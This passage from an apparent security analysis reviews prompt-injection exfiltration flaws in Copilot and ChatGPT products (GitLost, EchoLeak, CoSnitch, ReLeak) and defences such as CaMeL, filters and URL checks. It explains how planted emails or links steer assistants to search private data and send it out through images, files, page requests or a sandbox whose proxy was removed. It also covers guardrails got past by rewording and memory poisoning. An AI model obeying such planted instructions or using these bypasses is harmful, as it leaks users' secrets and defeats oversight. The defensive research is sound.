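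Switching off images would not have stopped this leak, because the workflow was designed to post a comment. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent the leak, but Noma got past them by trying different wordings. If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, those wordings would have exposed nothing private.

According to GitHub's documentation, the default access token for a workflow covers only the workflow's own repository, so someone has to grant wider access. GitLost therefore depended on the organisation's decision to grant that access as well as on the agent's behaviour. Teams might grant it because an agent that sorts bug reports can do a better job if it can read the private code behind a public product. Under Charcircuit's rule, an agent would lose its private access once it read a stranger's text, so a workflow meant to read strangers' issues would lose that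 access nearly every time.

### Keep untrusted text from steering the model

The most direct remedy would be a model that never follows a stranger's instructions. GitHub's principles for its AI agents, published in November 2025, include two rules with this aim. One requires stripping hidden text, which Trail of Bits had already observed the coding agent doing. The other requires the coding agent to accept comments in public repositories only from people with permission to change the code.

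Stripping hidden text barely inconveniences users, but it wouldn't have stopped GitLost, because the issue was visible and looked like ordinary office business. Ignoring strangers is stronger protection but more disruptive, because open-source projects rely on outsiders to report bugs and explain how to reproduce them. Ignoring strangers would also make little sense for Copilot Chat, which people use to summarise strangers' pull requests.

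#### Filters and trained resistance

Companies also train models to resist planted instructions and add filters to detect them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Published results for most of these defences had put attackers' success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

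The earlier results were so much better largely because their tests used fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Suppose a filter has an independent 99% chance of stopping each new wording. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has got through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The attacker can make those attempts on their own account and send the victim only the wording that worked.

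The product leaks are consistent with this. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, and Noma found the wording for its own attack by repeated testing. In an attack it called Reprompt, Varonis got round the guardrails in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, just by making its request twice in the prompt. Microsoft received the report in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Filters may still stop careless attackers, but a company shouldn't give an assistant access to secrets on the assumption that a filter will protect them.

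#### Separating the reader from the actor

A different approach, which GitHub was already exploring for VS Code, is to assume that untrusted text will sometimes fool a model and to limit what the model can do when that happens. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents one such system, called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. The software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that would send it somewhere it isn't allowed to go.

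CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office-style tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. However, someone has to write the policies on where data may go, and a summary of malicious text can still be false.

### Ask before data leaves, and check the address

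An assistant could also ask the user before sending anything out. GitHub's August 2025 post describes this safeguard in VS Code, where the agent needed confirmation to open a web page unless the site was on a trusted list. GitHub found that the check compared text patterns instead of working out which server the address pointed to, so an attacker could make an address look trusted. GitHub corrected the check.

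Confirmation prompts also rely on people reading them. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day will probably approve a harmful one too. An attack called Lies-in-the-Loop exploits people's trust in these prompts to get malicious code approved, and it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and the VS Code version of Copilot Chat.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, published in January 2026, described a way to ask users for approval less often. The system checks whether an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already seen the exact address in public. If so, the agent may open it automatically. An address the model has just made up to hold a user's password won't be in the crawler's index, so the system steers the agent elsewhere or warns the user. People who want to open new or rarely visited pages therefore see more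 warnings.

This resembles GitHub's reasoning about Camo in 2017, and CamoLeak suggests that it has the same gap. An attacker could publish one page for each character, as Mayraz did with images, and wait for the crawler to find them. Every address would then pass the check. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT, which the security company Radware published in January 2026, used a similar list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit.

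Limiting how many pages an agent may open on one unfamiliar site would make the theft much harder, although it would also get in the way of legitimate research tasks. With one page per character, stealing a 40-character key takes 40 visits. An attacker could cut that to 14 by publishing a page for every combination of three characters, but would have to get 857,375 pages into the index.

### CoSnitch: the assistant fetches the address itself

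Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. Such a link can fill in a question, but the user normally has to press Enter to send it. An undocumented addition to the link made Copilot run the question as soon as the page loaded, and Copilot kept running it even if the victim closed the tab at once.

Varonis researchers learned of the addition by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself. Copilot named the setting while explaining its refusal.

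The planted prompt then contained instructions for Copilot to search the victim's connected apps, such as Gmail or Google Drive, put the result into a web address, and summarise the page at that address. When Copilot requested the page, the attacker's server recorded the data. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text.

No image was involved, so blocking images in the chat window would not have stopped this. A check like OpenAI's should have stopped it, because no crawler could have found an address containing the victim's email.

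CoSnitch also included a flaw in Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. If the user asked for a summary of a malicious web page, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to those notes. The instruction survived a change of password and applied to later chats. Varonis writes that it persisted "forever", but also that users could delete it in their memory settings. This complicates Charcircuit's rule, because the system would also have to record where its memories came from. A chat that contains no stranger's text may still contain a note that a stranger planted earlier.

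Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of real attacks. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* puts the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and notes that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

### ReLeak: three new ways out

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*, written for Cato Networks. Cato had bought Aim Security in September 2025, so this was the team behind EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, an attacker sent an email, and Copilot picked it up while answering an ordinary question, even if the victim had never opened the email. Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA) failed again.

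By then, Copilot had more ways to send data out. Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, describes three:

- **Images.** The browser loaded an image through a trusted Microsoft service, which made its own request to the attacker's server. The browser's CSP had no control over that second request. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, identifies the service as Bing.
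- **Generated files.** Copilot saved a document containing a link with private data in it. One to eight minutes after the chat ended, Microsoft's servers requested the link, apparently to inspect it. The user didn't have to open the file.
- **Code.** Copilot can run programs in an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft, allows no network traffic. The researchers' code removed the environment's proxy settings and sent data straight to an outside server.

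The image route came months after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed a click. The file route widens the first lesson, because the request came from a document scanner long after the answer appeared. To block automatic requests, a company has to check everything that later handles the model's output, including its own security tools.

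Tighter permissions would have reduced what Copilot could leak, but they couldn't have closed any of these routes. As Tamilselvan points out, an employee's permission to read a file doesn't include permission to send it outside the company. Copilot was using employees' read access to send data out.

According to Antipov, AI agents directed by Cato's researchers wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This is also a warning about filters, because a patient attacker like the one in Nasr and colleagues' tests can now hand much of the work to AI agents.

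The table compares how long each fix took. Cato sent its reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so the ReLeak figures are ranges calculated from those dates.

| Flaw | What the victim did | Way out | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoLeak | Asked about a pull request | Images through Camo | At most two and a half months |
| EchoLeak | Asked a work question | Image through Teams | About five months |
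| CoSnitch | Clicked a link | Copilot's own page requests | About eight months |
| ReLeak, code | Asked a work question | Direct network connection | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak, files | Asked a work question | Link in a saved file | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, images | Asked a work question | Image through Bing | 87 to 109 days |

The EchoLeak figure relies on Willison, who dates the report to January 2025 and wrote in June that the fix was in place (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). GitHub was faster, probably because it could remove a feature instead of repairing it.

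Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Faisal's introduction attributes that assurance to Microsoft, but the article itself credits Cato and says only that Microsoft's advisory required no action from customers. The source matters because Microsoft has server records that could reveal an earlier theft and that Cato would not normally see.

### Advice from companies that sell protection

Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products. GitHub and Microsoft fixed flaws that such companies reported, so this is no reason to doubt the demonstrations. The security companies' advice on what customers should do next warrants more caution.

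After CoSnitch, Varonis recommended disconnecting apps that Copilot doesn't need, treating Copilot like an employee with privileged access, and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* also promotes the company's own product for monitoring access and automatically reducing permissions. GitLost still supports the advice to reduce access. The United Nations University (UNU), which sells no such product, also tells users to disconnect apps they don't need.

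The case for monitoring is weaker. Varonis says CoSnitch's outgoing request looked the same as any other page request from Copilot, which would make it hard to detect on the network. A monitoring tool might still flag an unusual search of someone's mailbox, but none of these cases tested that.

Aim Labs (2025) wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no administrator's setting or user's behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. It also said it was developing guardrails against such flaws, so it had an interest in persuading customers that the existing settings weren't enough. But the cases mostly support the narrower point that customers had to wait for the vendor. Customers could restrict what Copilot could read, but only Microsoft could change what its proxies and scanners would request.

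Some of the advice to individual users would not have stopped the attack that prompted it. Varonis and UNU both suggest that users check any prompt filled in by a link before it runs, but CoSnitch ran the prompt as the page loaded. UNU also suggests checking Copilot Personal's memory settings monthly, which is more useful because a planted instruction would stay there until the user deleted it.
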